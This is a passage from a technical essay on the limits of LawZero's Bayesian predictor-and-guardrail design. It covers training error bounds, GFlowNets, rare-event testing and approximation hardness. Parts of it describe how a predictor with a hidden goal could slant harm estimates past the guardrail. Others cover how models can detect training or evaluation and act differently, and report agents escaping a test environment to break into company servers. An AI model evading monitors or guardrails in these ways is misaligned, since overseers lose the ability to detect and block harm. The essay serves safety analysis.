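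The second expectation fails if the theory predicts no harm. Suppose a strategic theory has a posterior weight of 0.95, while an ordinary theory has 0.05 and gives some action a 0.5 chance of causing harm. If the strategic theory predicts with probability 1 that its agent will cause harm, the posterior probability of harm is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. But if the agent controls what the theory predicts and wants people to approve the action, the theory might put the chance of harm at 0.001. The posterior probability is then about 0.026. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second.

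Developers might still find the agent by asking for explanations. However, they would have little reason to investigate a low estimate of harm, and the explanation would have to describe the agent in terms they could recognize. Such a description may be unlikely if the agent exists only inside a long simulation.

The main theorem does not protect against this case, because it defines danger by the posterior's own estimates. A predictor that reproduced the slanted estimate would count as safe, and further training would only make it match that estimate more closely. The predictor would not deviate strategically from the posterior, because the strategy would already be part of the posterior. A top-set rule with α below 0.05 would block the action, because it would also take the ordinary theory into account.

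If people approve the action and then record the harm, the odds of the strategic theory against the ordinary one fall by a factor of 500, from 19:1 to about 0.04:1, and its weight drops from 0.95 to less than 0.04. The strategic theory could therefore tell very few lies of this size, but that limit offers little protection if one lie is enough to cause a catastrophe or to stop people recording the outcome.

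### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A network may compute something that never appears in its answers. In the standard example of eliciting latent knowledge, a network predicts what a security camera will show. To do this well, it may have to track whether a diamond is still in the vault and whether someone has tampered with the camera. People can ask it what the camera will show, but they have no reliable way to learn from it whether the diamond is there.

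Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in the usual version of the problem, a network's internal variables are anonymous, so nobody knows where to look for its beliefs. In LawZero's design, the unobserved variables are sentences that people can ask about directly. A component called the Explainer proposes the intermediate statements that the predictor reasons through.

These statements can make a false answer harder to sustain. Suppose a pump has a 0.5 chance of failing. The chance of harm is 0.9 if it fails and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A predictor can't justify an answer of 0.01 just by claiming that the pump won't fail, because the chance of harm would still be 0.1. It would also have to understate the risk from a working pump, and the training objective penalizes both errors.

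The check is weaker if the Explainer never mentions the pump. An explanation based only on the weather could be consistent yet leave out the main hazard, so a person reading it would find no contradiction. The false answer would still add to the loss.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem. A network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and an inner optimizer could give mostly coherent explanations while slanting the answers that matter for safety. Their definition of epistemic caution doesn't rule out hidden knowledge either, because it covers only the answers a predictor gives.

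The fallback argument, that a dangerous network must still produce harmful errors, is reasonable for harms that require many errors. But the loss doesn't depend on why an error occurred. A network that internally estimates a risk at 0.5 and answers 0.01 has the same loss on that question as one that answers 0.01 because it missed the hazard. More training may correct the oversight, but a network with a lasting goal might keep concealing the risk on rare questions where the loss is small.

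If the network matched the posterior perfectly, much of this problem would disappear. The posterior already takes all the data into account, so the network would have no better-supported estimate to conceal. The remaining risk would be that the meaning of its statements could drift.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* looks for safe ways to use predictors without solving this problem. It proposes asking them only for observations, such as what a camera on a researcher's desk will show. The paper identifies potentially fatal risks even if the predictor works exactly as intended. Suppose someone describes a research project and asks for the report that will appear a year later. The model may predict a report written by another AI. If that AI is likely to be deceptive, an accurate prediction will contain its deception, and the person who asked may not realize that an AI was involved. The paper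 therefore recommends asking for predictions of work done by humans in settings without advanced AI.

LawZero's predictor avoids repeating deception found in text when people ask whether a claim is true instead of what someone would write. But Bengio and colleagues note that it should still be able to predict text. For any opening words, a developer could define a statement for each possible next word, and the predictor's probabilities for those statements would reproduce an ordinary language model's output. A scaffold that used the predictor to write reports this way could pass on another AI's deception even if every probability matched the Bayesian posterior.

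## How much deviation a small training error permits

A hidden goal can affect a predictor's answers only while some training error remains, so the danger depends on how much deviation a small error allows. Suppose training has reduced a predictor's average excess loss over the posterior to 0.001 nats per query. If the loss were the same on every query, the answer to a question with a posterior of 0.5 would be off by only about 0.02.

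A low average error can also come from rare, large errors. Answering 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5 adds about 1.61 nats of expected loss. If the predictor matches the posterior on all other queries, it can make this error on 0.001 / 1.61, or about 0.062%, of queries and still have an average excess loss of only 0.001 nats. That is about 619,000 errors in a billion queries.

The mental-health chatbot example required 10,000 guardrail errors. Spread over a billion queries, they would add 0.000016 nats to the average loss, less than 2% of the allowance, so average accuracy alone does not exclude them. To exclude them through average loss alone, developers would need to get it below 0.000016 nats, and that threshold would fall as people used the predictor more. The cumulative bound for an exact posterior is stricter in this respect because its total stays fixed however long the sequence runs.

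This calculation gives the most deviation that a low average allows. It doesn't say how often training would produce such a predictor.

### A bound for errors of any size

The predictor could instead make smaller errors on more queries. Two standard inequalities limit this. By Pinsker's inequality, an answer of q where the posterior is p costs at least 2(p − q)² nats. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and averages ε, it can reach k on at most a share ε/k of queries. Together they give

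share of queries off by more than d ≤ ε / (2d²).

With ε = 0.001, predictions can be off by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of queries, and by more than 0.05 on at most 20%. The formula doesn't limit how many queries can have errors of about 0.022 or less.

The same reasoning gives a finite version of epistemic caution. At ρ = 0.1, each failure adds at least 0.0207 nats of loss, so failures can make up at most 4.8% of queries. Some failures can remain as long as the average loss on deployment queries is above zero. If that loss fell to zero, the share of failures would too, and the convergence that Bengio and colleagues assume would follow.

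### Errors about small risks

Log loss penalizes errors in small probabilities very lightly. The table shows the loss from understating a risk tenfold, and the largest share of queries on which a predictor could do so with an average loss of 0.001 nats.

| Posterior | Answer | Extra loss in nats | Largest share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.69% |
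| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 7.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 71% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000014 | All |

This is a problem for LawZero's guardrail, which measures changes in log-odds. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 100,000. That is a log-odds increase of 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 should block the answer. But if the predictor puts the risk at one in a million whether or not the answer is released, the guardrail finds no increase and releases it. Making this error on every query would use up less than 2% of the allowed training error.

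Developers could instead choose a loss that directly penalizes errors in log-odds, but they would then need accurate training targets for very small probabilities. If they estimated those targets from simulated cases, an event with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear only about once in that many cases.

### Giving safety questions more weight

Bengio and colleagues tighten these limits by requiring a minimum weight for safety questions, which are the guardrail's questions about harm. Safety questions must include every question whose released answer could change the probability of the specified harm. Questions that differ only by a consequence shuffle must also get equal weight, so developers don't train the predictor more carefully on one of two symmetrical outcomes.

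If safety questions get 10% of the training weight, a predictor with an overall average loss of 0.001 nats has an average loss of at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 nats on them, even if all its loss falls there. It can then answer 0.01 instead of 0.5 on at most 0.62% of them. Without a minimum weight, safety questions might make up only 0.01% of training. Their average loss could then be as high as 10 nats, and the predictor could make this error on every one.

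The requirement therefore sets a real limit where there was none, but the limit is not very strict. At 0.62%, it would still allow the chatbot's 10,000 errors over about 1.6 million guardrail questions. Raising the weight from 10% to 50% lowers the limit only to 0.12%. If ten kinds of harm share the original 10% equally, each has a weight of 1% and a limit of 6.2%.

The paper lets developers choose the minimum weight. This minimum applies only to the total, so most of the weight could go to questions with obvious answers. A predictor could do well on those and still make errors on the few difficult questions that a harmful plan depends on.

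### When deployment brings different questions

These limits all apply to the mix of queries in training, which may differ from the mix in deployment. Suppose the predictor answers 0.01 instead of 0.5 on 0.062% of training queries. If such queries are 100 times more common in deployment, they make up 6.2% of queries there. If they are about 1,600 times more common, they could make up all deployment queries.

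LawZero has a partial answer to this, because its training can also use questions that have no observed outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that this turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. Developers could, for example, train on rare but dangerous questions far more often than users would ask them.

They would still have to anticipate those questions, and training can cover only a small sample of them. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^150 different 50-word strings. Even if only a tiny fraction of these are meaningful questions, a network will have to generalize to nearly all of that fraction.

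### Recognizing training and testing

The most difficult change between training and deployment is one that the network can detect. A network that could detect when developers were measuring its loss might match the posterior during training and deviate afterwards. Its measured loss would then place no limit on its errors in deployment.

Current language models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Anthropic's models spanned the full range.

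These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they act on it unprompted. Li and colleagues also note that they had to assume the models answered honestly. The writing style of the model in each transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the ordinary transcripts appeared.

Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined represents evaluation and deployment differently in at least some layers. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

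LawZero researchers, including Bengio, looked for a signal of training that does not depend on the text. Developers sometimes train networks with dropout, which randomly sets some internal values to zero, and then turn it off for deployment. A network that detected dropout could infer that it was in training. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They applied either dropout or random noise to the internal values for one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

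The models were much worse at naming the disturbance. Only two, both from the Qwen family, got steadily better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger. Given labelled examples, seven of the eight learned the difference to some extent. According to their technical documentation, none of the models was trained with either disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that models trained with dropout might recognize it more easily, but they didn't test this or whether any model behaves differently as a result.

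A note added after the paper's first version quotes a June 2026 Anthropic report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". It also describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which AI agents, while reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader, escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

All this evidence comes from language models, and developers have also trained many of them with rewards. A predictor trained only to match the posterior might have no reason to use such a signal, but it could still detect one. Noise during training, which Bengio and colleagues suggest might help keep dangerous predictors rare, could be a signal. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring the loss with the same settings they use in deployment, but other clues, such as dates and writing style, would remain in the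 questions.

### What finite testing certifies

Suppose developers draw 10,000 independent test questions from the deployment mix and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^10,000. At r = 0.03% the chance is about 5%, so they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. That bound still allows about 300,000 serious errors in a billion queries.

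| Independent tests without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

To rule out the chatbot's 10,000 errors this way, developers would need about 300,000 tests without an error. The average loss is also estimated from a sample, which can miss rare errors. If one query in 100,000 has a large error, a sample of 10,000 will contain none of these queries about 90% of the time.

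The table also assumes that testers can recognize an error, which they can't do from the observed outcome alone. They would need questions for which they can calculate the posterior, and the predictor might perform differently on other questions.

### Forecasting failures that tests miss

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use ordinary tests to predict rare failures that have not yet happened. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have, say, a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. They measure this chance for each test query and use the ten highest values to project the chance for the worst query in a much larger set.

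The projection assumes that the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^-4 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-3. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from -4 to -3. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be -2.25 at 10,000 queries and about -1.7 at 100,000, which gives predicted probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%.

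Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, this happened 72% of the time, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For these answers, the predicted worst-case probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

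These results are useful, but the larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it offers no protection against a model that recognizes tests.

Newer methods need fewer samples to measure the individual probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal values so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the altered model's. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000. They could estimate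 probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs.

They also showed that a single test can be misleading. When they took the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Harmless rewording of one request raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply from about five in a trillion to about one in 700.

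Their method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might produce harm that the judge doesn't notice. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without an altered model by sampling more often from partial answers that seem headed towards the rare event.

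It is unclear how well any of this would transfer to LawZero's predictor. When the predictor answers directly, it gives one probability for each question, so the uncertainty is over which questions it gets wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) may be a closer match, since it estimates how much probability lies in the region of a network's internal values where a rare event occurs. But researchers would still need to know the posterior to tell which answers were errors.

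### Margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues propose to handle the remaining errors by using conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. With a margin, the guardrail blocks answers well before the estimated risk reaches the level that developers consider unacceptable.

The table shows how much this helps if developers know only that the average loss on guardrail questions is 0.001 nats. It assumes a simple guardrail that releases an answer when the estimated probability of harm is below a cutoff. Developers want to block any answer whose posterior probability of harm is 0.05 or more.

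| Guardrail's cutoff | Largest share of questions on which it wrongly releases an answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | No useful limit |
| 0.03 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.68% |

Widening the margin reduces wrong releases, but with diminishing returns, and it blocks more useful answers. With a cutoff of 0.001, the guardrail would withhold every answer that carried a risk of one in 1,000 or more, even if the predictor were perfect. The table's percentages are of all questions put to the guardrail. If the guardrail releases only a tenth of the answers, an overall wrong-release rate of 2.4% could mean that 24% of the released answers are too dangerous.

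The proposal works much better if developers know a limit on the error of each answer, because a margin of that size prevents every wrong release. Bengio and colleagues state the weaker version, which applies when the limit holds for all but a small share β of queries. The margin guarantees nothing for queries in that share. With an average loss of 0.001 nats and a margin of 0.04, Pinsker's and Markov's inequalities imply only that β is at most 31%. To lower this bound on β to 0.1%, developers would need an average loss of about 0.000003 nats.

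Withholding answers has a similar weakness. It works when the predictor's probabilities show uncertainty, but a predictor that has missed a hypothesis can give a wrong answer high probability. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest developing a separate estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates, so that the threshold could be stricter where errors are likely to be large. The estimator would need to fail on different questions from the predictor. If both missed the same hazard, the predictor would estimate the risk at 0.01, the estimator would report a small error, and the guardrail would release the answer.

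## How close learned posterior estimators get to the posterior

Developers would need smaller margins if trained networks came very close to the posterior. Nobody has yet shown that a predictor like LawZero's comes that close. As of November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the design and on language models, but no trained predictor that approximates a posterior. The nearest evidence comes from smaller systems whose answers researchers can check.

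Many of these systems are generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio helped develop. The survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) still presents them as a way to learn posteriors over graphs, often much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo. LawZero's 2026 paper doesn't commit to GFlowNets, but its Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, would also be an amortized sampler.

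### Trajectory balance

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, such as a theory symbol by symbol or a graph edge by edge. It is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a given positive score. If the score of a theory is its prior times its likelihood, the target probabilities are the posterior. Scoring one theory is often easy, but Bayes' rule also requires the total score of all the theories, which is hard to compute. A GFlowNet learns an estimate of that total during training.

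Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed an objective that checks one complete sequence of steps, or trajectory, at a time. It uses four quantities:

- **P_F(τ)** is the probability that the network follows trajectory τ.
- **R(x)** is the score of the finished object x.
- **P_B(τ | x)** is the share of x's probability that should come from trajectory τ. Several trajectories can build the same object, since a person can draw the same two edges in either order. For each object, these shares add up to 1.
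- **Z** is the network's estimate of the total score.

The loss on a trajectory is

[ln(Z × P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x)))]².

Suppose that each theory in the running example has a prior of 0.5 and gave the data a probability of 0.002. Each has a score of 0.001, so the correct total is 0.002. Each theory has only one trajectory, so P_B is 1. If Z is 0.002 and the network has a 0.4 probability of producing the theory that predicts harm, the loss on that theory is [ln(0.002 × 0.4 / 0.001)]², or about 0.05. The loss on the other theory, which the network produces with probability 0.6, is about 0.03. Both losses are zero only when the network produces each theory with probability 0.5.

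The general proof starts from a loss of zero on every trajectory, which means that Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x) for each trajectory τ. Summing both sides over the trajectories that build x gives Z × q(x) = R(x), where q(x) is the network's total probability of producing x. Summing this over all objects shows that Z is the total score, because the probabilities q(x) sum to 1. So q(x) equals R(x) divided by the total score, and this is the posterior probability of x.

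A similar guarantee holds if the errors are small everywhere. Suppose the logarithm inside the brackets is always within c of zero. Then Z × q(x) is within a factor of exp(c) of R(x), by the first sum, and Z is within a factor of exp(c) of the true total, by the second. These errors can compound, so each q(x) is within a factor of exp(2c) of the posterior. With c = 0.1, no theory's probability can be more than 22% too high or 18% too low.

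The same factor applies to any probability that averages over the theories. If the posterior probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, the network's theories would together imply a probability between 0.82 and 1.22 in a million. A guardrail that measures log-odds needs this accuracy for small risks, and a low average log loss can't provide it. But developers would have to know that the error was small on every trajectory, including those they never sampled.

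### An omitted theory

Whitammer and colleagues describe the usual practice of training a network on trajectories it produces itself, or on slightly more random versions of them. A network trained this way can omit a theory that has half the posterior probability and still have almost no measured loss.

In the running example, suppose the network almost always produces the harmless theory and sets Z to 0.001, half the correct total. Its loss on the harmless theory is then close to zero. If Z were correct, that loss would be 0.48, which developers could notice. The loss on the theory that predicts harm is very large, but it counts only when the network produces that theory.

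| Network's probability for the theory that predicts harm | Average loss on its own samples | Average loss if both theories were sampled equally | Chance that 10,000 of its own samples omit the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 11 | almost 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0085 | 42 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00019 | 95 | 99% |

In the last row, the network's probability of harm is one in a million, while the posterior is 0.5. A single sample of the missing theory would have a loss of about 191 and push the network strongly towards the right answer, but such a sample appears only once in a million trajectories. A less probable theory would be sampled even less often, so the correction would take longer to arrive.

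Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give a bound that shows how much depends on the choice of samples. They measure error by the symmetric KL divergence, which adds together the KL divergences in both directions. For trajectory balance, this is at most

D × √(k × average loss).

D is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's trajectory probabilities and the correct ones, and is at most 2. The coverage factor, k, is large if training rarely samples the trajectories on which these probabilities differ. In the last row of the table, each theory accounts for half the total difference, but the missing theory makes up only a millionth of the samples, so k is 500,000. The bound is then 9.8 nats, and the actual divergence is 6.9. If training had sampled both theories equally, with the same average loss of 0.00019, k would be 1 and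 the divergence could be at most 0.014 nats.

If training never samples the missing theory, k is infinite and the bound rules out nothing. The paper also describes a result by Lei and colleagues (2026) that avoids the coverage factor because, like the exp(2c) argument, it assumes a limit on the error everywhere.

### Exploration and outside data

The trajectory balance objective does not require the samples to come from the network. Whitammer and colleagues show that if training gives every trajectory positive probability, the average loss can reach zero only at the correct distribution. Developers can therefore add random exploration or "off-policy" data (trajectories from another source).

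This works well in the two-theory example. If 1% of training samples are random choices between the theories, the missing one appears in about 0.5% of samples. The average loss then rises from 0.00019 to about 0.95, and training has frequent chances to correct the error. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely choices more common, also helps. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, so the network would produce the missing theory about once in 1,000 samples.

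Random exploration is much less useful when there are many theories. If the missing theory is one of the roughly one billion strings that are 30 bits long, a training run that picks a random string 1% of the time will find it about once in 100 billion samples. Every theory has a positive probability, so the condition for the proof holds, but training will probably end before the theory appears. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a related result, that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to a measure of the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the target.

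Exploration can also revisit regions that a network has already learned. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example with several separate regions of high probability, where a GFlowNet trained with occasional random steps may keep sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresent the others.

Outside data can be far more efficient, because anyone who can write down a theory can score it directly. If a safety researcher suspects that the variable labelled "harm" refers to harm itself rather than to an instrument's record of it, developers can enter that theory and compute the loss of 191. This supports Bengio's proposal to check a network against every theory in the human literature, though that doesn't help with theories nobody has thought of.

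Training on outside data may also have drawbacks. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Lazar Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) found that GFlowNets are sensitive to offline and off-policy training, contrary to what researchers had generally believed. However, the networks' implicitly learned scores were robust to changes in the training distribution.

### Capacity and unfinished training

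Even with good coverage, a network's output can differ from the posterior because training stopped too early or because no setting of the weights represents the posterior. More training reduces only the first kind of error.

Rui Hu and colleagues separate the two by considering what small changes to the weights could correct. The rest of the error doesn't appear in the gradient, so training can come to a stop while it remains. Under their assumptions about smoothness and coverage, the symmetric KL divergence after T steps is at most proportional to

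capacity error + 1/√T.

Suppose that unfinished training contributes at most 0.1 nats of error after 10,000 steps, and limited capacity contributes at most 0.05. After a million steps, the first bound falls to 0.01 but the second stays at 0.05. A table with a separate adjustable entry for every step has no capacity error, but it would be impossibly large for theories about the world. The claim that more compute brings a predictor closer to the posterior therefore requires larger or better networks as well as longer training.

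da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, built a case in which the capacity error is easy to see. Their network starts from a graph of eight points, each connected to three others, and adds one connection. It has two options, which lead to different graphs with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. But a standard graph neural network represents each point by what its neighbourhood looks like, and in this starting graph all the neighbourhoods look the same to it. It must therefore give the two options equal probability.

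In all four examples tested, the standard network stayed at 50/50 throughout training, although the correct split was 10/90. A version that could also examine the graph resulting from each option learned the correct distribution. If the option with a score of 0.9 stood for a theory that predicts harm, the standard network would understate the danger by the same amount in every training run.

### Worst-case hardness

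Some posteriors are too hard for any practical network to approximate. In *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993), Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that no efficient method can approximate every posterior probability, even with an allowed error of almost 0.5, unless a large class of famously hard problems also has efficient solutions.

Estimating a posterior probability is hard even if any error below 0.5 is allowed. Suppose a complicated logical formula has 1,000 true-or-false variables, and some combination of their values satisfies it. Someone asks for the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the correct probability is above zero, so the variable can be true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the correct probability is below one, so the variable can be false. The person fixes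 that value, asks about the second variable, and so on. After 1,000 questions, the person has a combination that satisfies the formula, and finding one is a standard hard problem.

This result concerns the worst case, and many useful posteriors are much easier. It also doesn't imply that a network's errors will be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference is typically intractable, and their formal case doesn't cover corrections for finite compute. They expect a predictor to give an uncertain answer when it lacks the compute to settle a question.

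An uncertain answer can still be too low when harm is rare. Suppose that one of 100 switches causes an explosion, and that the data contain its number, encrypted so that nobody can feasibly decode it. An ideal reasoner would assign an explosion probability of 1 to that switch and 0 to the others. A practical predictor does best by answering 0.01 for all of them, at an average loss of only 0.056 nats. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 then allows every switch, including the one that causes the explosion, even though the predictor is well calibrated and has no hidden plan.

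### Comparisons with known distributions

The closest match in these experiments came from a simple test. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The original model strongly preferred some numbers, and its KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 3.37 nats. GFlowNet training reduced this to 0.0000975 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any group of numbers was then off by at most 0.7 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because it rewarded every valid number equally.

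That test had a known target and only about 100 possible answers. The same team also trained the model to produce chains of reasoning for arithmetic problems with three or four numbers, using a calculator that handled two numbers at a time.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
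| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet did much better than the alternatives, but its accuracy fell by more than half on problems with two more numbers than the shortest ones. Accuracy counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure distance from the posterior over chains of reasoning. To help with exploration, Edward Hu and colleagues mixed the model's own samples with others drawn more randomly and with stored examples, including 50 worked solutions. They describe exploration as an open problem, especially for more complex reasoning.

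Causal graphs allow a more direct comparison with a Bayesian posterior. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to infer which variables influence which. They used the detailed balance objective, which applies to single steps instead of whole trajectories. With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, so they could score every one and calculate the exact posterior. In 20 repetitions, each with 100 data points, the network's probabilities for individual connections and longer causal paths were close to the exact ones.

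The match was less close on real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The team scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random connection from an accepted reference graph above a random connection absent from that graph. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method scored 0.665, and the exact posterior, which other researchers had calculated earlier, scored 0.816. The gap suggests that the GFlowNet had not fully matched the posterior, although the score measures agreement with the reference graph, which may itself be incomplete.

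Deleu and colleagues also found that larger datasets made training harder. With more data, adding one connection can change a graph's score enormously, and the network has to reproduce those changes. In the earlier coin-like example, 500 tests shifted the log-odds between two theories by about 10, so 50,000 tests would shift them by about 1,000. More data can therefore make the posterior more accurate but harder for a network to approximate. With 50 variables, the GFlowNet remained competitive with other methods, but its results varied more, and the researchers suspected the network was underfitting.

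### Measures that miss omissions

When there are too many objects to list, researchers often judge a GFlowNet by indirect measures, some of which can't detect a missing theory. One popular measure, called accuracy, divides the average score of the network's samples by the average score under the target distribution, capped at 100%. In the running example, both theories have the same score, so a network that never produces the theory that predicts harm gets 100%.

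da Silva and colleagues found this problem in practice. They tested two GFlowNet variants that they had proved could have zero loss and still sample from the wrong distribution. Both scored 100% for accuracy on every task where the team tested them. A standard GFlowNet, which sampled much more faithfully, scored 94% when generating sets and 81% when generating sets with repeated items.

They propose a better measure, which compares the network's relative probabilities with the relative scores within small random groups of objects. It closely tracked the true error on two tasks where they could calculate both, and took up to 1,000 times less computation. It would reveal the omission in the running example as soon as one group contained both theories. But their implementation forms the groups from sampled trajectories, so the test would also omit any theory that the sampling never reaches.

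### Overconfident estimators

Some methods don't train on the network's own samples. In simulation-based inference, researchers draw a theory's parameters from the prior, simulate the data those parameters would produce, and train a network to recover the parameters from the data. The prior determines how often each theory appears, so a theory still appears in training even if the network gives it a low probability. In the running example, giving the theory that predicts harm a probability of one in a million would add about 6.2 nats to the average loss.

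Despite this advantage, the trained networks are often overconfident. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the main methods on seven problems, from a toy example to estimating the masses of colliding black holes. They trained with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and checked whether the methods' ranges of plausible values contained the true value as often as they should, such as 95% of the time for a 95% range. Every method produced ranges that were too narrow on at least one problem. This happened most with few simulations, but using many didn't guarantee wide enough ranges.

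These problems had at most three unknown parameters, and their simulators were correct by construction. A general predictor would have to work under far less favourable conditions in both respects. LawZero's predictor would also be hard to train on simulations alone, because nobody can simulate thousands of alternative worlds whose records resemble the actual scientific literature.

Hermans and colleagues found amortized methods less prone to overconfidence than methods that fit one dataset at a time. Some single-dataset methods run new simulations mainly where their current estimate puts high probability. If an early estimate wrongly excludes a parameter value, later rounds may never simulate it, and the estimate can become more overconfident with each round. A GFlowNet that trains on its own samples can get stuck in much the same way.

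An estimator can pass a coverage test without being close to the posterior. As Hermans and colleagues point out, a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass. A predictor could likewise be well calibrated about harm on average while ignoring evidence that a particular action is dangerous.

Later work reduced the overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) added a training term called balancing, which favours cautious estimates. The resulting networks were often close to calibrated or underconfident. Delaunoy also used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of the weights, to reduce overconfidence when simulations are scarce. Underconfident estimates still differ from the posterior, but they will often be safer for a guardrail than overconfident ones. If the posterior probability of harm is 0.99 and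 the network outputs 0.9, the guardrail still blocks the action.

### Random and systematic errors

Averaging several networks helps with errors that differ between training runs, but not with errors that all the networks share. Suppose four out of five networks omit the theory that predicts harm, and the fifth correctly gives it a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.1, which is enough for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 to block the action.

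The experiments contain both errors that vary between training runs and systematic errors. Hermans and colleagues averaged five networks trained on the same data and consistently got wider ranges than a typical single network gave, so some of the error probably varied between runs. But some of these averages were still overconfident, and when they trained each network on a different resampling of the data, averaging didn't always widen the ranges. The 50/50 split that da Silva and colleagues found is entirely systematic, because every network of that type must make the same mistake.

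An error can also be random across training runs but systematic across questions. Chance may decide which theory a GFlowNet loses early in training, but if it loses the theory that predicts harm, it could understate the risk at all fifty steps of the harmful project.

Smaller mistakes can spread in the same way. Da Silva and colleagues analysed a GFlowNet whose choices form a branching tree, and showed that an error near the start can do more damage than one near the end. Suppose each of ten steps has two options and all 1,024 final objects should be equally likely. If the first step is split 60/40 instead of 50/50 and the later steps are correct, 512 objects each become 20% less likely than they should be. If the first step in writing a theory decides whether "harm" means harm itself or an instrument's record of it, an error that favours the record lowers the probability of every theory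 in which harm can go unrecorded.

None of these experiments tested whether a network's errors depended on the effects its answers would have. They show that ordinary training can produce errors that are all in the same direction without any hidden goal, and such errors can still amount to a strategic deviation.

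## Whether coordinated errors are as rare as the bound needs

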